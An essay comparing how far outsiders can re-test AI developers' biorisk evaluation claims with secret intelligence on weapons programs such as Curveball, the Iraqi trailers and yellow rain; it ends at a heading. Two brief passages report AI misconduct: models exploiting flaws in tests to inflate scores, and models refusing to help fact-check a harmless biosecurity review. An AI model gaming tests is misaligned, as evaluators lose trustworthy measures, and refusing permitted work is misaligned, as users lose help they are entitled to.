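# How Far Outsiders Can Check AI Developers' Biorisk Claims, Compared with Secret Intelligence on Weapons Programs

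## What it takes to re-test a claim

A biorisk claim is an AI developer's statement that a model does or does not give meaningful help towards a biological weapon. Developers make these claims when they release models, and governments and the public act on them. States have made similar claims about one another for much longer, such as that a foreign government is running a hidden weapons program or that its forces have used a toxin. Those claims usually rest on secret intelligence. State agencies hold this evidence, and outsiders cannot examine its sources or raw material.

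An intelligence claim concerns a hidden fact in another country. Outsiders cannot visit the site or question the informant, and they have seldom learnt whether such a claim was true until a war, a defection or a change of government opened the files. It took an invasion to settle the American claim, which relied heavily on an informant codenamed Curveball, that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories. A biorisk claim concerns an AI model, which is a very large file of numbers. Other people can run the same file later, on their own computers and with their own questions, as often as they can pay to. An outsider could therefore re-test the claim by making a fresh check on the same model. The obstacles are getting permission, the cost, missing documentation and the worry that a thorough public test would itself teach people something dangerous.

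How far outsiders can re-test a claim depends largely on whether they can get the model's parameters, the numbers set by training (also called weights). Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, run them and alter them. Outsiders can use a closed-weight model only through the developer's service and on the developer's terms. Open weights make a claim easy to check, but if the claim turns out to be wrong, the mistake is very hard to correct. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) points out that monitoring, revocation and output screening all require the developer to still control the deployment.

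The evidence behind a biorisk claim comes mostly from tests of the model's biological knowledge and skill. Public versions of a model refuse many of the relevant questions, so testers prefer a helpful-only model, which OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines as one that answers any request, even a harmful one. Testers then try to bring out the model's full ability with prompts, tools, a computing budget and sometimes further training. This is called elicitation, and the elicitation gap is the difference between the ability a test brought out and the ability a more determined user could bring out. Some developers also measure uplift, which is how much better people do a task with the model than with comparison resources, usually the internet.

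The developer compares the results with a capability threshold, the level of ability at which its own policy requires stronger safeguards. According to *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum's account of its member AI companies' practice, a developer whose model crosses a threshold has to add safeguards and then judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The developer publishes the results with the model in a system card, also called a model report. Developers omit some details deliberately because they are information hazards, meaning true information that could help someone do harm if published. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, gives as examples detailed instructions for acquiring a weapon and little-known facts about specific pathogens.

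### Four kinds of check

The most direct check is to repeat the developer's own test on the same model. According to the Frontier Model Forum, repetition tends to expose coding errors in the original test, biased scoring, and scores that shift with trivial wording changes. Repetition requires a near-identical version of the model and the exact prompts and scoring rubrics, which the forum concedes outsiders often cannot get. Developers also retire models quickly, so *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) calls for "stable" access, which lets a checker keep using the old version after its successor arrives. Even a faithful repetition will miss a dangerous ability if the original questions missed it.

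A new test on the same model can find what the developer's questions missed. But a disagreement between the two tests is hard to interpret. *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice*, the outline of an international group of evaluators that the Nuclear Threat Initiative helps to convene, treats a result as describing one specified system under one specified procedure. Careful reporting can show that two teams used different procedures, but not that they measured the same ability.

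In a review, an outsider reads the developer's records and methods but runs no tests. A good reviewer will notice that a supposed test of weapon-building measures only general microbiology, or that the developer has treated a lack of evidence of risk as evidence that there is no risk. But a reviewer cannot catch errors that appear only when the test is run, as the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges. Developers favour review when few outsiders have the computing power for a re-test, which was OpenAI's reason for choosing it for its open-weight model gpt-oss. A review is also limited by the records the company hands over. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sorts audits into four levels by how much the auditor must trust the company. Only at the top level could auditors rule out serious deception by the company, and the upper two levels are not yet technically or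 organisationally feasible.

The remaining option is to wait for events, which is how most intelligence claims were tested. *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*, from SecureBio, a non-profit that builds biology tests for AI models, ranks four kinds of evidence from weakest to strongest: theoretical argument, tests of models, uplift studies in real laboratories, and actual incidents and near misses. SecureBio hopes that nobody ever gets the strongest kind. Even an attack might not settle whether a claim was right, since investigators would have to show that the attacker would have failed without the model. SecureBio expects the first offenders to be people who were already nearly capable of an attack, and notes that the investigations of the American anthrax letters and of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo took years. A long period without attacks would be even weaker evidence,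 because it is consistent with both a harmless model and a dangerous one that no capable person has tried to misuse.

### Five things a checker needs

To re-test a claim without waiting for events to settle it, a checker needs the model or object, the test, the procedure, the rule for interpreting the result, and the right to publish. These requirements are the same for a suspected weapons factory and a language model.

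Checkers can have different levels of access to an AI model. Charnock and colleagues distinguish black-box access, where the checker sends questions and reads answers, from grey-box access, with a limited view of the model's internal workings, and white-box access, with a full view and the freedom to train the model further. A checker who has only the public product is worse off than with any of these, because the product's refusals hide what the model could do and its usage limits may keep the sample too small. Refusals can interfere even with harmless work. Turner (2026), in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, describes asking AI agents to fact-check a literature review on biosecurity tests. Nearly every model refused at some point, and Turner went back to proofreading by hand.

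Outsiders may also be unable to get the test itself. If the questions are public, developers may train on them, deliberately or not, and the score then reflects memory. Evaluators therefore keep held-out test sets, which neither developers nor the public can see. The closer a test comes to a real attack, the stronger the case for secrecy, and SecureBio accepts that this may mean giving up outside scrutiny, apart from private sharing with auditors. Even when a test is published, a developer may use a modified version. McCaslin and colleagues note that OpenAI turned ProtocolQA, a published multiple-choice test of laboratory protocols, into an open-ended one for its o3 model. The change made the test harder and more realistic, but anyone who ran the published version would not have been repeating OpenAI's test.

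The procedure covers the prompts, tools, computing budget, number of attempts and grading method. Even a small difference in settings can change the score. NTI gives the example of running a model at "high" instead of "max" reasoning effort, which reports do not always mention. Elicitation is also slow, and Charnock and colleagues record that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release.

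A score means little without a rule, fixed in advance, for what counts as dangerous or safe. McCaslin and colleagues show how to write one with an invented example, in which human novices score 60% on a multiple-choice test that is easier than real laboratory work. Under their rule, a model that scores below 60% lacks the ability being tested, while a higher score is only minor evidence of danger and calls for more testing. Real rules can be less clear. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) examines a trial for Claude Opus 4 in which people with only the internet scored 25% and the threshold for significant additional risk was five times that baseline. Read literally, that requires a score of 125%. The system card did not give the range of possible scores, so readers could not tell whether the threshold could be reached. Ho and Berg doubt that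 fear of information hazards explains this kind of omission.

Finally, a checker who finds something must be free to report it. The contract excerpts OpenAI released in 2025 require outside testers to get written approval before publishing, and they class the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. One excerpt exempts results obtained with publicly available versions. But companies do not sell helpful-only versions of their closed models, so the tests that matter most for biorisk need approval. OpenAI describes its review as a check on confidentiality and accuracy, and it lists several critical-area assessments that testers later published. Brundage and colleagues warn that developers can influence the timing and scope of an assessment as well as its publication. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from the Canadian government department ISED, instead calls for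 as much transparency as possible by default, with enough detail for others to replicate the work where feasible.

### Why "can" is easier to establish than "cannot"

One genuine success proves that a model can do a task. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, call this a lower bound on what the model can do. The checker must still confirm that the success is genuine, because models sometimes find a shortcut through a badly built task or have already seen the answers. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that METR, a non-profit evaluator, first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take humans roughly 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after reviewers excluded successes that came from exploiting flaws in the tests.

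Failures are much less informative. Suppose that a tester gives a model ten independent attempts at a task and sees ten failures. If the model's true success rate is p, the chance of ten failures in a row is (1 − p)^10. At 95% confidence the tester can reject only those values of p that make this chance smaller than 5%. Solving (1 − p)^10 = 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26.

If a model fails ten attempts in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as about one in four, using a 95% confidence limit. A hundred straight failures would lower that limit to about 3%, and it takes 299 to push it below 1%. Low rates can matter because a malicious user may also try repeatedly. If a model's true success rate is 10%, a tester who makes ten attempts has a 35% chance of seeing only failures, while a user who makes ten attempts has a 65% chance of at least one success. That user must still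 recognise the good answer among the bad ones, which in biology may require a laboratory.

This calculation accounts only for chance. The 26% is an upper limit on the success rate with the tester's own prompts, tools and budget, and the rate may be far higher with better elicitation. Barnett and Thiergart give an example from computer security. In one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a class of software flaws. When another team gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts. More computing can have a similar effect. OpenAI cites a cyber evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute in which a tenfold larger computing budget raised performance by up to 59%. Scores were still rising at the largest budget tried, so they are only a lower bound on ability.

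Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests cannot set upper bounds on a model's abilities. Other evaluators are less strict. SecureBio treats a bad score from a properly elicited model as real evidence of safety, but warns that a false all-clear does far more harm than a false alarm. NTI requires that the test be sensitive to the ability in question and that the elicitation be adequate. Barnett and Thiergart allow a partial exception when the concern is human misuse, because testers then need only get more out of the model than likely attackers could. This is possible in principle if testers have helpful-only models and further training that attackers lack, but open weights remove most of that advantage.

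The less strict view is reasonable for weak models, because a model that fails easy questions after a serious effort to elicit its best performance is unlikely to coach anyone through hard laboratory work. But few easy questions remain that a new model might fail. Ho and Berg found that by June 2025 models had almost reached the maximum score on most public biology benchmarks. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that many tasks no longer give any information and that recent gains are concentrated in the difficult ones. A developer who now wants to claim that a model cannot help an attacker has to point to failures on hard tasks, but a model might fail those and still be useful to one.

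### From a score to a risk

Even a perfect re-test would measure only a model's answers, and the chance of an attack also depends on other things. The review by Chan and colleagues explains why a model's score may not reflect that risk. In the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about why laboratory experiments go wrong, the leading model scored 43.8%, against 22.1% for virologists answering within their own specialities. An outsider with the questions and the model could confirm the model's score. But accuracy on written or computer-based tasks may not predict success in the laboratory. Training data that resemble the test questions can inflate scores, and so can tuning a model to the benchmark. Some tests of biological sequence models reward simple statistical cues, such as sequence length, rather than biological understanding.

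Chan and colleagues present evidence that AI helps people mainly with digital tasks and that hands-on skill remains a substantial barrier, but they also cite an analysis according to which experts exaggerate this barrier. More written questions will not settle that dispute.

An attack takes more than laboratory skill. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) describes a chain that runs from a malicious intention to a biological idea, to data such as a genome, to a live agent, to growing and testing it, and to releasing it. Newer models have made the paper's conclusion that AI posed no immediate risk out of date, but the chain still applies. NTI requires anyone inferring a change in risk from a test score to state the actor, setting and route to harm, and to give evidence that the model removes or weakens a bottleneck on that route or makes the harm worse. A higher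 score on a knowledge test may change the risk very little if the bottleneck is access to materials, but a model that can troubleshoot may change it a lot if the bottleneck is finding out why an experiment keeps failing.

Uplift studies in real laboratories get closer to the question than benchmarks do, but they cost more. SecureBio estimates that a large study costs millions of dollars, while building a benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands. A new generation of models may also arrive two months after the results. SecureBio suggests running a few good laboratory studies, finding which test scores track their outcomes, and using those scores to estimate the effect of later models. A biorisk claim also depends on who might attempt an attack, with what skills and in what laboratory, and nobody can re-test that part. Those people are hidden much as a foreign weapons program is, so developers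 and their checkers have to rely on judgement, as intelligence analysts do.

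## Iraq's alleged mobile biological weapons laboratories

The American claim that Iraq was making biological weapons in factories on trucks and railway wagons came mainly from Curveball, an Iraqi chemical engineer who had sought asylum in Germany. Most of what outsiders know about his case comes from the WMD Commission, a panel led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb that President Bush appointed after the invasion of Iraq in March 2003. Its members could read every document the intelligence agencies had used, and they reported in March 2005.

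### A source the Americans could not question

Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, interviewed Curveball and passed his information to the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence arm. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the DIA circulated almost a hundred reports from him. According to the Iraq Survey Group (2004), the team that searched Iraq for weapons after the invasion, Curveball said that Iraq had built seven mobile production units, that three of them had begun making biological agents, and that he could name six places where the units had stood. He also claimed to have been present in 1998 when an accident during production killed twelve people.

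The BND would not let American officers question Curveball, telling them that he refused to speak to Americans and knew no English. One American did meet him, in May 2000. A Defense Department officer on loan to the CIA wanted to know whether he showed signs of exposure to a biological agent or vaccination against one, as his story about the accident implied. The result was inconclusive, but the officer noticed that Curveball seemed to have a terrible hangover and spoke excellent English.

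Nobody in Washington took responsibility for vetting him. DIA officials saw their agency as a "conduit" and left analysts to decide whether the reports were believable. The analysts who mattered most worked at WINPAC, the CIA's centre for weapons analysis. Without access to him, they could assess little more than whether his account was consistent and technically possible, and they decided that it was. American contractors also built a copy of the design he had described. FAS's *How Did U.S. Assess Iraqi Bioweapon Production?* highlights the official verdict, "it works". This showed that the design was feasible, but it did not show that Iraq had built such a plant.

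Analysts had one real test of Curveball's account. He had described trailers driving in and out of a building at Djerf al-Nadaf, a seed-processing site. In 2001 two foreign intelligence services pointed out that satellite images showed a wall across the route. The analysts set this aside because the rest of the story seemed plausible, and they speculated that the Iraqis had put up a temporary wall to fool satellite surveillance. They had no rule for what evidence would count against the source. Similarly, when UN inspectors spent years looking for mobile factories without finding any, the CIA took their failure as a sign that the factories were well hidden.

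American analysts suspected trickery because Iraq had concealed a large biological weapons program from inspectors until 1995. They had badly underestimated that program and did not want to make the same mistake again.

### The estimate and the speech

In an October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate, the American intelligence agencies jointly expressed "high confidence" that Iraq possessed biological weapons. Less than two years earlier, they had written that they could not confirm whether Iraq had produced biological agents. The alleged mobile factories were the main reason for the change. The agencies attributed their information about the factories to "multiple sensitive sources". Curveball had supplied about a hundred reports on them, and three other people had supplied one each. The DIA had declared one of those three a fabricator in May 2002, but it never withdrew his report, and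 analysts were using it again within two months.

The agencies also called Curveball "credible" in the estimate. They meant that his account was technically plausible, but a reader outside the agencies would have thought they meant he was reliable. They did not mention that they had never had direct access to him.

The doubters were operations officers in the CIA division that dealt with the BND. In the autumn of 2002 their division chief asked a BND representative over lunch for access to Curveball. By the division chief's account, the representative replied that Curveball was "crazy" and possibly a fabricator, and that the BND would deny this view in public. On 19 December one of the division's managers told colleagues at a CIA meeting that nobody had properly vetted Curveball and that they should not rely on him. A WINPAC analyst answered that his reporting was detailed, technically accurate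 and corroborated by another source, and the analyst prevailed. The next day the BND again refused an interview, but agreed that the United States could use the information publicly if it protected the source. In late January the CIA asked for transcripts of the German interviews. Its station in Germany was still trying to get them when it warned headquarters that nobody had been able to verify the story. The operations officers had good reasons for doubt, but without an interview or the transcripts they could not test Curveball's claims.

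On 5 February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell told the UN Security Council that the United States had first-hand descriptions of at least seven mobile factories, according to the UN summary of his speech. PBS (2003) reported that he showed illustrations of them based on the testimony of four defectors. Nobody had told Powell about the doubts over Curveball, or that one of the four was a known fabricator. The division chief later said that he had warned the CIA's director, George Tenet, and its deputy director, John McLaughlin, shortly before the speech. Tenet denied this, and McLaughlin said he remembered no warning. The WMD Commission could not establish exactly where the warnings stopped, but it noted that they became milder when written down and as they moved up the chain of command. The public saw the illustrations but could not learn that anyone in the CIA distrusted Curveball.

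### What UN inspectors could check

UN inspectors had returned to Iraq on 27 November 2002, and they could visit sites and report openly on what they saw. UNMOVIC, the UN commission that employed them, counted more than 550 inspections, all without notice, at about 350 sites by the time of its quarterly report. The Iraqis nearly always let the inspectors in promptly. On 7 March 2003 Hans Blix, who led UNMOVIC, told the Security Council that his teams had looked into the alleged mobile factories at declared and undeclared sites. According to the UN text of his briefing, they had seen food-testing laboratories, mobile workshops and containers of seed-processing equipment, but had found no evidence of banned activity.

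Finding an empty building was weak evidence against a mobile laboratory, which could have been driven away. To test the claim properly, the inspectors needed random checks on the roads, and Blix was still asking Iraq to help work out how to conduct them. They also needed frank conversations with Iraqi scientists, but only 10 of the 38 people they asked for a private interview had accepted the UN's terms. Blix expected the remaining verification to take months, according to the UN summary of the meeting. The inspectors had access to sites and the right to publish, but they had no suspect vehicle to examine and no procedure yet for finding one. *Notes for briefing the Security Council on UNMOVIC's Readiness to Resume Operations* (Blix, 2003) records that the UN withdrew them all on 18 March, the day before the war began.

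### The trailers

After the invasion, the alleged laboratories seemed to have been found. On 19 April 2003, Kurdish forces near Mosul seized a trailer fitted with tanks, compressors and a large steel vessel. In May, American forces found a second, incomplete trailer beside al-Kindi, a military research centre in Mosul. The Pentagon announced the first find on 7 May, although experts had found no trace of biological weapons on the trailer. *Coalition Forces Have Iraqi Mobile Bioweapons Facility* (Rhem, 2003) quotes the Pentagon's intelligence chief, Stephen Cambone, as saying that experts could see no function for the trailer beyond producing such weapons.

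On 25 and 26 May nine technical experts examined both trailers in Baghdad. Their report, the Jefferson Project's *Technical Engineering Exploitation Report of Iraqi Suspect BW-Associated Trailers* (2003), describes a vessel with no stirrer, no effective means of sterilisation and few of the instruments that fermentation needs. Some people had suggested that the Iraqis trapped the exhaust gas to avoid detection. The team calculated that this would require filling about 160 gas cylinders in a day, changing the bank of five every 45 minutes. It concluded that the trailers could not work as a mobile biological production system in their present form and appeared to be for making a gas by chemical reaction. The gas could be hydrogen, although making it this way carried a substantial risk of explosion. The team sent out a summary on 27 May, but its report was secret.

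The next day the CIA and the DIA published *Iraqi Mobile Biological Warfare Agent Production Plants* (2003) and called the find the strongest evidence yet that Iraq was hiding a biological warfare program. They did not mention the engineers' summary. Preliminary samples had tested negative for five standard agents, which the agencies had expected because they suspected the Iraqis of decontaminating the trailer. Officials at al-Kindi said the trailers made hydrogen for weather balloons, which the agencies called a plausible cover story. Where the equipment differed from Curveball's description, they inferred that Iraq had improved the design. They also treated Curveball's recognition of the trailer in photographs as confirmation, even though they were using the trailer to corroborate his account.

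Some physical evidence supported the agencies. The preliminary samples contained two chemicals that did not fit hydrogen production, and the trailer was larger than the usual equipment for filling weather balloons. Earlier inspection teams had also thought biological production possible. But the agencies dismissed sceptical experts in the press partly because those experts were not on the scene and probably lacked full access to the information, even though the nine engineers had been on the scene two days before. The public did not hear the engineers' side until August, when the New York Times ran an article headed "Iraqi Trailers Said to Make Hydrogen, Not Biological Arms" (cited in Cirincione 2003).

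### The search that settled it

The Secretary of Defense and the CIA's director set up the Iraq Survey Group after the fall of Saddam Hussein, according to *Finding the Truth* by Duelfer, who later led the group. Its investigators could at last question the people Curveball had named and measure the buildings he had described. They identified nearly ninety people with possible links to the story and interviewed more than sixty, none of whom supported it. They visited Djerf al-Nadaf six times. Two-metre walls blocked the ends of the building where trailers had supposedly entered. The Iraqis had built those walls by 1997, when a unit was supposedly inside, and the metal at those ends showed no trace of former doors. At another site the doorways were too low for vehicles of the size described. Looters had destroyed a third site, and the staff at another were too new to know its history. The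 group therefore wrote only that it could not confirm that a mobile program had existed.

The Iraq Survey Group was much firmer about the trailers, judging that they were "almost certainly" for hydrogen. The first trailer lacked all eleven features of a working fermentor that the group checked for, and adding ten of them would have required major rebuilding. The group also repeated the exhaust calculation and found that a 36-hour run would produce about 729,000 litres of gas, while the five cylinders could hold 20,000 litres, less than 3% of it. The vessel contained aluminium hydroxide, a by-product of one method of making hydrogen. Al-Kindi's managers provided a 2001 contract for two hydrogen generators and records of the tests. They had also listed a hydrogen "production station" in a December 2002 declaration to UN inspectors, although the CIA and DIA had cited Iraq's failure to declare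 the system as one reason for suspicion.

Expert opinion alone would not have settled the question. Soon after the discovery, investigators showed the trailers to six Iraqis who had worked on the old biological weapons program or helped to conceal it. One was 95% sure that the trailers were for biological use, and another was 85% sure. A third said that anyone who called them biological should be fired. Everyone the investigators asked about hydrogen dismissed the idea that the trailers were for making it.

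Curveball's own story collapsed over the same months. His former supervisors said he had lost his job in 1995, the year he claimed the secret program had started at his workplace. Travel records showed he was abroad at the time of the supposed accident. CIA officers finally questioned him in March 2004, and he could not explain the wall at Djerf al-Nadaf. The CIA withdrew his reports that May. In the meantime, according to the Los Angeles Times, officials had punished critics inside the agency who provided proof that he was lying.

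The WMD Commission blamed the DIA for not trying to check Curveball, analysts for believing what fitted their theories, and managers for not passing on the doubts. It also questioned whether the agencies should have based such a broad conclusion almost entirely on one source they had never gained access to, even if nobody had had a reason to distrust him. The commission had no authority to investigate how policymakers had used the intelligence, so even this unusually well-informed review covered only part of the path from Curveball's claims to the war.

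### What secrecy protected

The BND and the CIA had serious reasons to protect their source. Shortly before Powell's speech, CIA officers warned in an internal message that Iraq would kill the family Curveball had left behind if anyone exposed him. A detailed public account of his colleagues, workplaces and the fatal accident could have been enough for the Iraqi security services to identify him. Nobody could be sure in 2002 that he had nothing true to reveal, and if his story had been true, publishing it would also have told Iraq which sites to clear. An agency that exposes an informant will struggle to recruit others, and one that breaks a foreign partner's conditions may receive less intelligence from that partner.

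But these reasons for keeping his identity and most of his story from the public do not explain why an allied service could not interview him in private. The BND's representative said the service kept silent in public because it did not want to be embarrassed. The American agencies could also have told readers of the estimate, without endangering anyone, that the claim depended almost entirely on one man whom they had never been able to question.

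### The aluminium tubes

Source protection cannot explain the other major error in the same estimate. In 2001 American agencies learnt that Iraq was trying to buy tens of thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes, and they obtained samples when a shipment was seized abroad. The CIA believed the tubes were rotors for gas centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. The Energy Department, which has most of the government's nuclear expertise, thought they were more likely casings for Iraq's 81-millimetre artillery rockets.

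Anyone with a sample could measure the tubes, and the measurements suggested they were for rockets. They had exactly the same dimensions, including wall thickness, as the tubes Iraq had used in its rockets in 1996. The alloy was also the same, as Iraq had declared to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The Energy Department had circulated the rocket's dimensions within the government in August 2001. Yet the two main rocket analysts at the Army's intelligence centre, who advised that the tubes were a poor fit for rockets, later said they had not known those dimensions. In September 2002 a CIA officer proposed getting the specifications of the Italian rocket on which the Iraqi one was based. The CIA refused because it had already decided the tubes were for centrifuges.

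Tests of the centrifuge theory were less clear-cut. Oak Ridge National Laboratory found that enrichment with tubes of this diameter was possible but inefficient, and that Iraq would need 10,000 to 14,000 machines to make enough uranium for one bomb a year. A CIA contractor then spun the tubes to test their strength, and its results in January 2003 suggested that they were too weak. After the CIA objected to the method, the contractor supplied corrected figures suggesting that the tubes were strong enough, but the Energy Department did not accept the correction. All the agencies agreed that the tubes could be used in centrifuges. The CIA repeatedly stressed this agreement to policymakers, although the dispute was about what Iraq intended to do with the tubes.

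In the estimate, most agencies called the tubes "compelling evidence" that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program. The Energy Department and the State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed about the tubes. The agencies that sided with the CIA included the one that intercepts communications and the one that interprets satellite images, neither of which specialises in centrifuges. The Energy Department weakened its dissent by accepting on other grounds that Iraq was rebuilding the program, partly because of a report that Iraq was seeking uranium from Niger. When the IAEA received the documents behind that report, it quickly recognised them as forgeries. One of them dated a meeting to Wednesday, 7 July 2000, which was a Friday.

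The IAEA also concluded before the war that the tubes were probably for rockets, and the Iraq Survey Group later agreed. An AI model is more like the tubes than like Curveball, because a tester who has it can examine it directly. Skilled testers inside and outside the American government had examined the tubes and reached the right answer, but the agencies making the claim were free to overrule them.

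## Yellow rain and Sverdlovsk, where samples or a site could be checked

Nobody outside the intelligence agencies could question Curveball, but in two earlier disputes with the Soviet Union outsiders did get something to test. They obtained samples of an alleged weapon called "yellow rain", and their findings discredited the American charge. After an anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk, they waited thirteen years to reach the city, then found that the American agencies had been right about the cause. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who led the outside work on both disputes, was right about yellow rain but at first wrong about Sverdlovsk.

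### The yellow rain charge

On 13 September 1981 the American Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, announced in West Berlin that physical evidence from Southeast Asia contained high levels of three trichothecenes, toxins that certain moulds produce. He accused the Soviet Union of supplying them to its Laotian and Vietnamese allies, who were fighting Hmong rebels in Laos and resistance forces in Cambodia. If the charge was true, the Soviet Union was violating the 1972 treaty banning biological and toxin weapons. In two reports to Congress in 1982, the State Department listed about 400 alleged attacks since 1975. *The Yellow Rain Affair* (Meselson and Robinson, 2008) reports that no Western observer had seen any of them. Meselson was a party to the dispute, and *The "Yellow Rain" Controversy* (Tucker, 2001) gives the government's case more space.

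Refugees most often described a yellow liquid that fell like rain, and some handed in leaves or bark with yellow spots. The US Army's laboratory found no known chemical weapon in this material. In July 1981 Sharon Watson, a toxicologist in military medical intelligence, noticed that the reported symptoms resembled trichothecene poisoning. The government sent leaf and stem fragments from Cambodia to Chester Mirocha, a plant pathologist at the University of Minnesota. He reported three trichothecenes in them and none in vegetation from outside the alleged attack zone. Joseph Rosen of Rutgers University found trichothecenes and a synthetic chemical in yellow powder that ABC News had picked up at a refugee camp. Tucker counts six positive environmental samples in all, plus positive blood, urine or tissue from 20 people.

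### Other laboratories look for the toxins

Defence laboratories in four countries also looked for trichothecenes in material from the alleged attacks, and none of them found any. Meselson and Robinson give these counts:

| Laboratory | Samples from alleged attacks | Trichothecenes |
|---|---|---|
| University of Minnesota | about 80 of blood and urine | in nearly 40% |
| US Army Chemical Systems Laboratory | 251 environmental | in none |
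| Porton Down, Britain | about 50 environmental, 20 of blood and urine | in none |
| Swedish defence research institute | about 50 | in none |
| French defence research centre | number not given | in none |

Three of these laboratories tested parts of the same sample, a yellow material that an aircraft had supposedly sprayed in Laos on 13 March 1981. Minnesota reported 143 parts per million of the trichothecene T-2, its highest reading for any sample from an alleged attack. The Army laboratory and Porton Down should have been able to detect a few parts per million in their portions, but neither could confirm the finding.

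Meselson and his colleagues concluded that the early results were probably false positives. The Minnesota laboratory had published more than twenty papers on work with substantial amounts of trichothecenes in the previous four years, so traces could easily have contaminated the samples. The Army and Porton Down had found that they needed new glassware for every analysis. In 1987 an analyst at the military's own medical intelligence centre tabulated Minnesota's results for 146 people who had served as controls and found that 24 had tested positive. The analyst concluded that the blood and urine samples could not be used as evidence of attacks. Army experiments on monkeys also showed that the main breakdown product of T-2 was a useful sign of poisoning in blood for only about six hours, whereas the refugees had given their samples weeks after the alleged attacks.

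Defenders of the charge replied that the toxins had decayed before the government laboratories looked for them. According to Tucker, they pointed out that most of the samples that tested negative had never been sent to Minnesota or Rutgers and had sat on a shelf for months. An investigator at the Naval Research Laboratory had also found that trichothecenes could disappear from a leaf's surface in less than a week. The defenders were right that most of the negative results were not re-tests of positive samples. But decay is a poor explanation for the results from the sample that three laboratories shared, because it reached Minnesota seven months after the alleged attack, when a toxin that vanishes in a week should already have gone.

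Mirocha and Rosen did agree in one important case, where both found high levels of trichothecenes in tissue from a Cambodian fighter who had supposedly died after an attack. Their agreement makes a mistake in one laboratory less likely, but it does not show how the toxin got into the body. The levels were highest in the stomach and gut, and Meselson suggested that the man had eaten mouldy food. Watson objected that nobody had ever found high concentrations of T-2 in a tropical country. Canadian military scientists also reported trichothecenes in the blood of 5 out of 270 Thais who had not claimed to be victims.

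The public learnt of the negative results slowly. Porton Down's tests ran until September 1984, but the British government did not give Parliament the results until May 1986. The US Army gave the Senate its total of 251 in 1992. British and French ministers had publicly endorsed the American charge in 1982 and 1983, although their own defence laboratories never confirmed it.

### Pollen and bees

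The yellow spots were easier to investigate than the toxins, because a microscope was enough to show what they were made of. In January 1982 a scientist at Porton Down saw that one sample was mainly pollen. Scientists in several countries later examined at least 100 samples and found that all were mainly pollen. American officials disclosed the pollen in November 1982 and argued that the weapon's makers had added it so that the toxins would lodge in the lungs. Watson called it a "very clever, clever mixture". This would have worked only if the dried material floated up as dust, which the samples had no tendency to do.

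Both the Army and Meselson gave samples to Joan Nowicke, a pollen specialist at the Smithsonian Institution. Meselson got some of his from Australian and Canadian government scientists, so he did not depend on the American government for samples. Nowicke found pollen from plant families common in Southeast Asia, and no two spots had the same mixture, even on a single leaf. A weapon made in a Soviet factory would have been much more uniform.

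In April 1983 Meselson and a colleague described the spots by telephone to Thomas Seeley, a Yale zoologist who had studied wild honeybees in Thailand. Seeley concluded that they were bee faeces. Bees digest the contents of pollen grains and excrete the empty shells, and the grains in the ABC News sample were hollow. They did not yet know whether Asian bees defecated together, in showers that people could mistake for aircraft spray. In March 1984 Seeley, Meselson and the Thai bee specialist Pongthep Akratanakul saw this happen near Chiang Mai. The shower lasted several minutes and left hundreds of thousands of yellow spots over an acre or more. The bees were flying too high to be easily seen. The following month a joint team from the Defense and State Departments went to check, and a shower fell on the team's doctor and interpreter. Chinese scientists had published the same explanation in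 1977, after villagers in Jiangsu mistook a yellow rain for poison from aircraft.

The joint team also checked the refugees' testimony. In 1979, Army interviewers had spoken only to people their Hmong interpreters had selected as eyewitnesses. The joint team went back to earlier witnesses and looked for other people who had been in the same places. One man who had described seeing attacks and six deaths now said he had heard about them from others. A former resistance leader who had lived for years on Phu Bia, the mountain where most of the Laotian attacks had supposedly occurred, said he had never experienced one. In November 1985 the team told Washington that its information was too incomplete or implausible to support conclusions. The government did not publish this, and outsiders learnt of it from telegrams released under the Freedom of Information Act. As Robinson, Guillemin and Meselson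 pointed out in *Yellow Rain* (1987), the administration was still repeating the charge to Congress that year.

### What the defenders still argue

Watson and two other intelligence analysts who had worked on the case still stood by it when Tucker interviewed them between 1996 and 2000. Defenders ask why bees that had flown over the region for centuries caused alarm only where communist armies were fighting rebels, and why reports of lethal attacks dropped sharply in 1983. They also find it hard to believe that people in widely separated places imagined the same sickness and deaths. Meselson answered that the reports depended on American officials coming to the camps and accepting what they heard. People already suffering from disease and bombardment could have blamed the yellow spots for their symptoms.

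This explains the samples well, but it cannot rule out that some unknown chemical was ever used. Laos and Vietnam refused to let a UN team visit the alleged attack sites, and in December 1982 the team reported that it could neither prove the charge nor disregard the circumstantial evidence. Other evidence counts against an attack. Nobody ever recovered a contaminated munition, and a retired CIA officer wrote that hundreds of captured or defecting Vietnamese soldiers had known nothing about such weapons. American officials said they had compelling secret evidence, but the government refused Tucker's requests to declassify it. *Katz and Singer Yellow Rain* (2022), a set of class slides from the University of Chicago, presents the academics' explanation as the main competing theory. Haig's claim about trichothecenes now has very little support. The broader suspicion that somebody used some chemical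 is much harder to test, because no independent team reached the villages while the evidence was fresh.

### A plausible Soviet story

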